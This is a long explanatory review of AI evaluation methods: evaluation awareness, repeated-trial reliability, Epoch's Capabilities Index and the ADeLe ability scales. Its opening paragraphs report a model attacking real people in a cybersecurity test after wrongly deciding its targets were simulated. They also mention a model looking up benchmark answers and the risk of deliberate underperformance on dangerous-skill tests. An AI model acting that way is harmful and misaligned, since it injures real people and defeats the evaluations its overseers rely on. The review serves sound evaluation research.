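A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's cybersecurity test in simulation to find out why the model had attacked real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes everything as a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test may behave as it does in tests.

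Awareness is a smaller problem for tests of capability than for tests of behaviour. A test of behaviour measures what a model chooses to do, and the model may choose differently if it believes it is being watched. A model that knows it is sitting a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems, so the 43% and 96% figures are little reason to doubt Mythos 5.2's scores in mathematics or programming. Awareness can still distort a capability score if the model recognises the benchmark and finds its answers, as Opus 4.6 did, or if it recognises a test of dangerous skills and deliberately underperforms.

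Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or try to remove the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic inhibited Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated and repeated some of its tests, including behavioural audits and a test of biology knowledge. This approach depends on finding the right representations, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

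### One success or success every time

A system that succeeds on 80% of independent tries at a task has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 51.2% chance of succeeding all three times ($0.8^3$). Researchers call these measures pass@3 and pass^3, and a careless reader could easily confuse them.

| Success rate on each try | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
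|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97.0% |

An average of 80% over a whole benchmark doesn't reveal how a system will do on repeated tries. It might succeed 80% of the time on every task, as in the table. Or it might always solve four tasks in five and never solve the fifth, in which case both measures would be 80% and a user could learn which jobs to keep away from it. To tell these systems apart, an evaluator has to run each task several times. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with what they call outcome consistency:

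$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$. The system that always solves the same four tasks in five gets 1, and the one that succeeds 80% of the time on each gets 0.36. A system that always fails also gets 1, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it.

They applied this and 11 other measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, which has 165 problems for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. From τ-bench they used only the 26 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. The models became much more accurate over the 24 months, but their overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on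 GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

The flat trend in overall reliability is weaker evidence than it looks. The overall figure averages consistency, robustness (how well a model handles rewordings and faults) and predictability (how well its confidence matches its results). Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the figure, and another two ninths measure how well models handle faults and changed data formats, where most already scored near the maximum and so could improve little. The separate results for outcome consistency support the conclusion better. If anything, they overstate the models' consistency, because with only five runs a system that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The study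 also used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and with 26 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

Unreliable systems are easier to use if they can detect their own failures. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they were no better than older models at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and some of the most recent models were worse. A person who checked only a model's low-confidence answers would therefore still miss many of its mistakes.

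Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall figure, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. They also want more independent agents to meet a higher standard of reliability. Coding assistants have spread despite their inconsistency because a programmer can review the code before using it. Nobody reviews an unattended customer-service agent's actions before they take effect, and on τ-bench the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

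## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Even a well-run benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was far more capable than the first. Two of its much later models, o1 and o3, would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Tracking progress from the early models to the later ones therefore requires combining several benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, describes a way to do this, which Epoch uses to publish one score per system, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

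### The case for a single number

A plain average of benchmark scores can't compare systems fairly, because systems rarely take the same tests. The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations. A weak system that took only easy tests could have a higher average than a strong one that took only hard tests. A common scale accounts for the difficulty of each test, so researchers can use it to compare systems that have no test in common. It reuses existing scores, and a computer can fit it in seconds.

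One number per system, along with each benchmark's difficulty and slope (explained below), accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method predicts scores, because the researchers had fitted it to the same scores.

A stricter check used METR's time horizons, which were not part of the index. The researchers fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the systems that METR had measured, then tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. When they used each of the 18 benchmarks with enough data in place of the index, the median explained was 62%. Six of the 18 did better than the index, but each had data on at most 13 systems, and high correlations are easy to get with so few. So the combined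 scale is a better single measure of general progress than a typical benchmark.

### Item response theory

Exam boards have long had to compare students who took different papers. Item response theory, the statistical method they use, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. The index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{expected score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

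Here $C_m$ is the capability of system $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings. The formula is the logistic curve with a slope added, and the expected score is still 50% when capability equals difficulty.

The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A system needs to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Steep benchmarks separate systems of similar ability well but are useless for the rest. Spreading the items over many levels of difficulty gives a shallower slope and a wider range, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that it also leaves fewer items at each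 level, which makes the results noisier.

Systems that take more than one benchmark make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose that three benchmarks all have a slope of 1. System A scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the medium one, so its capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the medium benchmark's. The medium benchmark is therefore two units harder than the easy one. System B scores 73% on the medium benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so its capability is one unit above the medium benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard benchmark's. This makes the hard benchmark two units harder than the medium one. If system C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, it is two units more capable than A, even though A and C have never taken the same test.

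Real scores don't fit together so neatly, so a computer has to find the values that come closest to matching all of them. The calculation also requires enough useful overlap among the scores. The current version, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, includes a system only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about the system's capability.

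Even perfect data wouldn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the researchers had to choose them by hand. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. They first set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

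### The leading systems on the index

These scores come from Epoch AI's 1 September 2026 data. The two systems that anchor the scale have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

| System | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
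| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 151–155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among models not trained to do this, the best score rose by 6 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Extending Epoch's trend line from June gives about 168 for the next record by that date, and Fable 5.2's score is at the very top of the 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174.

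The intervals are wide compared with the gaps between leading systems. Fable 5's interval covers more than six points, or over five months of progress at the recent rate. Three other systems in the September data scored within a point and a half of Fable 5, so the order of the four could easily be wrong. In 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every system at once. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch made the change to get better-justified intervals and to compare systems directly.

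### Equal progress on unequal benchmarks

The formula also shows why raw scores are a poor guide to the speed of progress. Take several benchmarks with a slope of 1.5 and a system whose capability rises from 3 to 4:

| Benchmark's difficulty | Score at capability 3 | Score at capability 4 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99.75% | 99.94% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 81.8% | 95.3% | 13.5 |
| 3.5 | 32.1% | 67.9% | 35.8 |
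| 5 | 4.7% | 18.2% | 13.5 |

The system has improved by the same amount in every row. A reader who saw only the first benchmark would conclude that nothing had changed, but would infer a breakthrough from the third alone. The second and fourth gains are equal in points, but the gain on the hardest benchmark could be reported as a near-quadrupling of the score.

Watching one benchmark over time causes a similar mistake. If capability rises by one unit a year from 1 to 5, the scores on a benchmark of difficulty 3 are 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. Progress seems to speed up and then slow down, although capability rose steadily. The index corrects for this by giving each benchmark the most influence at the capability levels where its scores still change.

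### The general factor

The index assumes that a single number can describe a system's capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to test how much that number leaves out. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between systems, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

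The first component captured about half the variance. The 12 benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, even though they covered subjects as different as graduate-level science, programming and games. A system that does well on one of them tends to do well on the others. The second component barely exceeded what random data would produce, and the rest did not exceed it.

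The second component gave positive weights to tests of working with a computer over many steps, and negative weights to tests of video, physical intuition and the hardest mathematics. When the analyst showed it to a colleague, the colleague said, "it's Claude". Anthropic made the five systems that scored highest on it, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest. A similar difference was still visible in 2026. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, although it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

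Half the variance is a lot for one dimension to explain, but there are two reasons to treat the figure with caution. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled them in from the five most similar cases, which could strengthen whatever pattern the real scores had. The general factor will also look large when a sample contains several generations of models, because the newer ones will beat the older ones at nearly everything. It would probably explain less of the difference between systems released in the same month, which is what a buyer cares about.

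The number of dimensions is also unsettled. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index to allow several dimensions and found four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to act as an agent, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. Four of its ten runs reached a somewhat different solution, so there may be too few scores available to determine four dimensions reliably.

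### A deep cause or a contingent one

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores on such different tests rise together. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that systems have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay for the training.

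AI's history contains examples of both. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about tasks that no developer has trained for. If the cause is deep, a system with a higher index score should be better at such tasks, for example cataloguing beetles or settling a boundary dispute. If it is contingent, a system with a higher score should be better mainly at tasks similar to those developers have already worked to improve.

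Epoch regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' spending on specialised training data also supports that explanation, though they might spend the money even if the training generalised well. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right, since unequal preparation mattered a good deal but one factor still dominated after they removed the differences in preparation.

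A benchmark of an unusual task that no model was trained on could help to separate the two. If scores on it rose with the index, the cause would look deep. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. There is also a selection effect, because tests on which leading models do badly attract attention. A developer could test this more directly by training a model heavily on one kind of task and measuring how its performance on other kinds changed.

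### The units of progress

Epoch AI makes the strong claim that a 10-point gain on the index should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. For most practical purposes, a degree is the same amount of heating at either end of a thermometer, but a student who goes from 40 to 50 marks on an exam has not necessarily learned as much as one who goes from 85 to 95. The index falls somewhere between these two cases, because its intervals come from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention.

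A change of units shows how much depends on this choice. Replace each capability $C$ with $c=e^{C}$ and each difficulty $D$ with $d=e^{D}$. The same expected scores then come from

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{c^{\alpha}}{c^{\alpha}+d^{\alpha}}$$

Both versions make identical predictions, so no benchmark result could support one over the other. But a system that improves by equal steps on the first scale improves by equal multiples on the second, so a straight line on a chart of the first becomes an exponential curve on a chart of the second. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential".

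This difficulty, sometimes called the Y-axis problem, explains why two well-known charts give such different impressions. Progress on Epoch's index looks like a steady climb, while METR's time horizons shoot upwards. The Rosetta Stone researchers found that the two are related by

$$\text{time horizon}=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

on the index's original scale. At the rate they measured, 0.55 units a year, this means a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold each year. The charts mostly show the same progress in different units. Time at least has a meaning outside the statistics, whereas an index point has none.

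Any such change of units preserves the order of the systems and any sudden change of pace. If progress suddenly more than doubles in speed, a smooth rescaling multiplies the speeds just before and just after the change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A break in the trend is therefore a safer conclusion than a gradual curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and reasoning models are apparently the cause. But the exact ratio of 14 points a year to 6 depends on the units, because each rate covers about two years and a different stretch of the scale.

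There are other reasons for caution about the break. The three measures overlap, because the index includes mathematics benchmarks and another measure consists entirely of them. Benchmark makers also respond to current models, and if their new tests changed at the same time as the models, the change in the tests could appear in the index as a change in the models. When the Rosetta Stone researchers tried an earlier method of detecting acceleration on simulated data without any, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. On real data, it put the break in spring 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out. So some acceleration is likely, but its date and cause are less certain than the two neat trend lines suggest.

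### What goes into the index

A system's score depends partly on other systems' results, because new results change Epoch AI's estimates of how hard the benchmarks are. Fable 5.1 had a score of 164 when Lee compared it with GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had 166 by 23 October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Further tests of Fable 5.1 may have contributed to the increase, but Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for systems with no new data.

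The choice of systems can also affect a trend. METR's assessment of Anthropic included a trend on the company's own version of the index. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models, according to the website Globaia.

Choosing the benchmarks is a larger decision. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. The general index also has almost no benchmarks for some subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity version because the general index had almost none. These versions show where a system is unusually strong for its overall level, but they can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because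 Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified's broken tests and memorised solutions. Combining many benchmarks averages out their errors only if the errors are unrelated. Suppose each of 40 benchmarks misstates a system's score by about six points. If the errors are independent, their average will be off by about one point. If a fifth of the variance in the errors is shared, perhaps because the developer trained its system on exam-style questions, the average will be off by nearly three points, and adding more benchmarks will hardly help.

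Some of these shared errors favour particular groups of systems. There is some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index understates how far these models trail the leaders. Developers may also publish only their flattering results, so Epoch adds its own tests and scores from independent leaderboards. The newest, hardest benchmarks probably look more difficult than they are, because hardly any system has yet scored well enough on them to show where the curve starts to rise.

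### Decisions that suit a single score

The index is most useful for rough comparisons over long periods, or between systems tested on different benchmarks. For example, Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models trail the leaders in cybersecurity by six to seven months, which would be hard to work out from individual benchmarks. An error of a month or two would seldom matter to a policy analyst, but the true gap might be longer because tuning open models to benchmarks can inflate their scores.

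A firm choosing among dozens of systems can use the index to draw up a shortlist. It should then check the version of the index for its own field, if there is one, and the benchmarks where each system does better or worse than its overall score predicts. The overall score is a weak basis for choosing among the shortlisted systems, because the intervals of leading systems often overlap. It also doesn't show whether any of them is good enough for the job. Hong found that even the top two systems on the index fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees. A specialised system may also get a low score despite being excellent at the one thing the firm needs.

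The index gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174, 24 points above GPT-5, but a regulator can't tell from that score whether the system could help someone make a weapon. To set a safety threshold, a regulator would need a scale whose levels describe what tasks require and stay the same when new systems arrive.

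## Rating tasks and systems on the same ability scales

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) set out to build scales with fixed levels that describe what a task requires. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), gives each item a demand level for each of 18 abilities, based on how much of that ability the item requires. A system's results on the rated items determine its own level on each ability, and these 18 levels make up its ability profile. Because tasks and systems are rated on the same scales, an evaluator can compare a system with a task it has never attempted.

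### Eighteen rubrics

Each ability has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 (the item doesn't need the ability at all) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it, which can make the item harder without demanding more skill.

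Those two features matter because a system may have memorised a familiar item, and because a long item gives it more chances to make a mistake. Ten easy sums marked as one item are much harder to get all right than a single sum, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. ADeLe also records a nineteenth measure, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* defines as the chance of error when guessing. For a question with four equally plausible options, it is 75%.

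The Sally-Anne test, for example, may require level 4 in modeling other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

Zhou and colleagues wanted a given level to be equally demanding on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve an item at level $l$, so one in 10 at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They took this rule from education statistics and did not check it separately for each ability. A follow-up by Romero and colleagues, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), tries to fill this gap with test items that people have already answered. Those people don't represent the world population, so the follow-up uses a language model to help estimate how the whole world would have done.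 *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, considers that extrapolation too fragile to rely on for now.

Zhou and colleagues also say that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2, and that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). This is not true of the logistic curve they use. With a slope of 1, a system whose ability is 4 has log-odds of 2 on level-2 items and 0 on level-4 items, rather than the 1 that halving would give. The levels are useful for describing what a task requires, but nothing in the method justifies calling one system twice as able as another.

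### Rating 16,108 items

The items came from 20 benchmarks, most of them presented at AI conferences in 2024. Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 items and removed more than a quarter. They dropped items that appeared to have wrong answer keys or unclear wording, and items on which two language models could not confidently agree whether OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered correctly. GPT-4o then rated the demands of the remaining 16,108 items, producing 289,944 ratings.

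To check the ratings, five people applied the rubrics to 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They then met to settle the larger disagreements. The agreement score compares the variance in the ratings with the variance expected if raters picked levels at random, so 0 means no better than random and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before they met, and agreement between GPT-4o and the ratings they settled on averaged 0.86.

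This is good agreement, but all five human raters helped write the paper, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. GPT-4o also made some large errors. It rated the question "What are the results of fertilization?" at level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters gave it 0. The choice of rater seems to matter little as long as the model is strong. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, but it fell to 0.74 with a much smaller Llama model.

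### From success rates to an ability level

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on the items: six from OpenAI (up to o1), five of Meta's Llama 3 models, and four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. For each model and ability, they plotted the success rate at every demand level and fitted a logistic curve. The model's ability is the demand level where the curve crosses 50%.

Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences, and its average score on the items used to measure this ability was 62%. If an evaluator filled the test with copies of the level-5 items, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because extra copies don't change the success rate at any level.

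Most items need several abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell why a system failed. For example, a question might need level 2 of the ability to model other minds and level 5 of medical knowledge. A system that gets it wrong may lack only the medical knowledge, so the failure doesn't show that it is bad at modeling other minds. Ideally each item would need only one ability, but such items are rare. Covering every combination of levels isn't possible either, since 18 scales with six levels each have about 100 trillion combinations.

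Zhou and colleagues compromised by leaving out items that demand more of some other ability than of the one being measured. To measure success at level 2 of social understanding, for example, they use only items that demand no more than level 2 of any other ability, which excludes the medical question. For knowledge of natural sciences, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 items.

The rule helps, but it can still count a failure against the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of an item that needs level 4 of formal science and level 3 of natural science, and a system with abilities of 6 and 1. The system will probably fail because its natural science ability is too low. The procedure counts this as a failure in formal science and leaves the item out when it measures natural science. The method is meant to reveal uneven profiles, but this error may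 make them look flatter than they are.

The profiles still show that larger models had higher levels on the knowledge scales. Reasoning models had higher levels on logical and quantitative reasoning and, less predictably, on modelling other minds. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest.

Unlike scores on Epoch's index, a model's levels don't change when an evaluator adds other models to the study, but they do depend somewhat on which items are used. For example, if nearly every item that requires advanced logic also requires advanced mathematics, the curve for logic will partly reflect mathematical knowledge. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations affect their estimates.

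### What the benchmarks measured

Evaluators can also use the demand ratings to check construct validity directly, by comparing what a benchmark's items require with what its makers say it measures. Zhou and colleagues used two criteria. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if its items require a wide range of levels of that ability, defined as an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is specific if the average demand is below 2 for every ability it is not supposed to measure.

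Here are two examples from their results, with average demand levels in brackets:

| Benchmark | Abilities claimed, in ADeLe's terms | Claimed abilities it is sensitive to | Other abilities it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMath (olympiad problems) | Abstraction, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, formal science | Abstraction (3.1), logical reasoning (3.4) | Attention (2.3), identifying relevant information (2.6) |
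| MedCalcBench (medical calculations) | Quantitative reasoning, formal science, natural science | None | Attention (2.0) |

Only five of the 20 benchmarks were sensitive to any ability they claimed to measure. Nine were sensitive only to other abilities, and six were not sensitive to any. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the 20 has both high sensitivity and high specificity.

That verdict is harsher than the evidence warrants. A benchmark containing only items at level 4 of logical reasoning would fail the sensitivity test because its range is too narrow, yet it could be excellent at separating systems with abilities near 4. The verdict also depends on how a benchmark's stated purpose is translated into ADeLe's terms. MedCalcBench is meant to test whether a model can extract a patient's details from the question, which sounds much like the attention that it supposedly measures by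 accident.

A lack of specificity is the more serious fault, because a system can then fail for a reason the benchmark's users don't suspect. The Civil Service Examination is supposed to test logical reasoning, but the demands that varied widely across its questions were for knowledge of applied and social sciences. A reader who saw a low score might blame the model's logic when the model lacked the knowledge.

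### One model, four reasoning tests

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B is a small reasoning model with abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction, which includes induction. Its scores on four tests that people use to measure reasoning ranged from 13.3% to 90.5%:

| Test | Score | Typical reasoning demands | Main knowledge demands |
|---|---|---|---|
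| GSM8K | 90.5% | 0 to 2 | Elementary mathematics |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Mostly 3, some 4 | Advanced mathematics |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Around 3, a few 4 | Advanced natural and applied science |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Mostly 4, a few 5 | Advanced mathematics |

The top and bottom rows, each read alone, might lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason. The profiles explain most of the contradiction. GSM8K requires far less reasoning ability than the model has. Even if the model's quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, though a fall to 1 would lower it a lot. OlymMATH Hard requires about as much reasoning ability as the model has. The logistic curve is steepest at that point, so a modest rise in difficulty lowers the score by many points.

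Scores on GPQA and OlymMATH Easy are nearly the same, but for different reasons. GPQA requires less reasoning, but it also requires specialised scientific knowledge that a 14-billion-parameter model is likely to lack. Learning more facts would probably raise the GPQA score more than further training in logic would.

The profiles explain the order of the scores better than their size. If an item needed just one ability at level 4, a system with an ability between 4.2 and 4.5 would succeed slightly more than half the time, but this model got only 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. This is probably because an item can need several abilities at level 4 at once. On logistic curves with a slope of 1, the model's three reasoning abilities give success rates of 62%, 57% and 55%. If these were independent and the model needed all three, it would succeed about 20% of the time. The items also demand a lot of mathematical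 knowledge, which could lower the rate further. Comparing a task with a profile one ability at a time will therefore overestimate success on tasks that are demanding in several ways.

Zhou and colleagues use the same approach to explain why researchers have disagreed for years about whether language models can reason. Some of the positive claims relied on SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems that mostly need level 1. A negative claim in 2025 relied on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems need levels 4 and 5. Both sets of results are compatible with models that can reason up to a certain level.

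Their account of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, is more debatable. That paper reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there are enough discs. According to the demand ratings, extra discs mainly make the puzzle longer, while the reasoning demands stay moderate. But avoiding mistakes over a long chain of steps is arguably part of reasoning, and ADeLe separates the two by definition.

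### Predicting success on single items

A stricter test of the scales is whether they can predict which items a system will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to estimate the model's probability of success on an item from the 19 numbers that describe it. They then tested each forest on items that were not in its training data.

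They judged the forecasts in two ways. AUROC is the AUC that Desai and colleagues used, the chance that a success had a higher forecast than a failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error measures whether the percentages are accurate. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into ten bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compares the average forecast in each bin with the actual success rate:

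$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of items, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average forecast in the bin, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the bin's items that the model got right. If the forecasts in a bin average 80% and the model gets 76% of the items right, the gap for that bin is four percentage points.

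Forecasts need both good calibration and a high AUROC. Suppose a system gets 70% on a benchmark and an evaluator forecasts a 70% chance of success on every item. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated for that benchmark, but their AUROC is 0.5, the most a plain average can achieve, because they don't distinguish the items the system will fail from those it will pass.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. "New tasks" means the forecaster had not trained on any items from that task, and "new benchmarks" means it had not trained on any items from that benchmark.

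| Information used for the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 measures | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful measures | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The system's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With all 19 measures, the calibration error was 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also tried two forecasters that use the text of the question. The first, a Llama model trained for this over about 300 hours on a graphics processor, did about as well on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79. The second, a simpler method based on word meanings, scored 0.74 on new tasks. Both did much worse on new benchmarks, probably because they had learned quirks of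 the benchmarks in their training data.

The scales contain information that carries over to new tests, but Zhou and colleagues got much of the benefit by simply asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, that single rating had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the full set, but its calibration error was more than twice as large. Six measures did nearly as well as 19, though this result may slightly overstate their performance because the researchers chose the six after seeing which were most useful. A short list of demands may be enough to predict success, while the full profile is more useful for understanding why a system fails.

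Unusualness, length and guessability do not describe skills, yet they predicted success on familiar tasks slightly better than the single difficulty rating did. Some of the apparent difference in the ability that benchmark items require comes from how people wrote the questions.

### Deciding whether to trust a system

An AUROC of 0.75 means that if you take one new task a system will get right and one it will get wrong, the forecasts will rank them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. That's accurate enough for deciding which work to check first, but not for skipping checks on the rest.

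Suppose that a system would fail on 200 of 1,000 requests, and the firm using it can afford to have a person handle 200 of them. It passes on the 200 requests with the lowest forecasts. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the results would be roughly as follows:

| How the firm picks the 200 requests | Failures avoided | Failure rate on the other 800 |
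|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 20% |
| Forecasts with an AUROC of 0.75 | 90 | 14% |
| Forecasts with an AUROC of 0.84 | 115 | 11% |

Cutting the failure rate from 20% to 14% may be worthwhile for a firm that drafts marketing emails, but a hospital would still have far too many failures and would not know which requests they affected. Calibration is more encouraging, with an average error of about four points on new benchmarks. Forecasts of this kind can reasonably estimate how often a system will succeed on a large batch of new work, even if they are often wrong about single cases.

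Results also varied between models around the average of 0.75. With demand ratings from DeepSeek-V3, AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 for o1, which was the most accurate of the 15 models and the most like those people use today.

Publicity for the method has overstated its accuracy. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the research, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy". That number appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of correct predictions. For example, o1 got 84% of the items right, so predicting that it would succeed on every item would be 84% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

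Removing hard-to-grade items may also have improved the results. Zhou and colleagues argue that such items need not be easier or harder than the rest, and that noise in the ratings and grades lowers their results. Both points are reasonable, but real users' requests include ambiguities, so performance on cleaned-up items is probably closer to the best case.

### Too few hard items

ADeLe's scales have no upper limit in principle, but the current items reach only about level 5. Excluding items dominated by another demand leaves 1,390 items at the top level for knowledge of applied sciences, 19 for attention, 13 for modelling other minds and just one for verbal expression.

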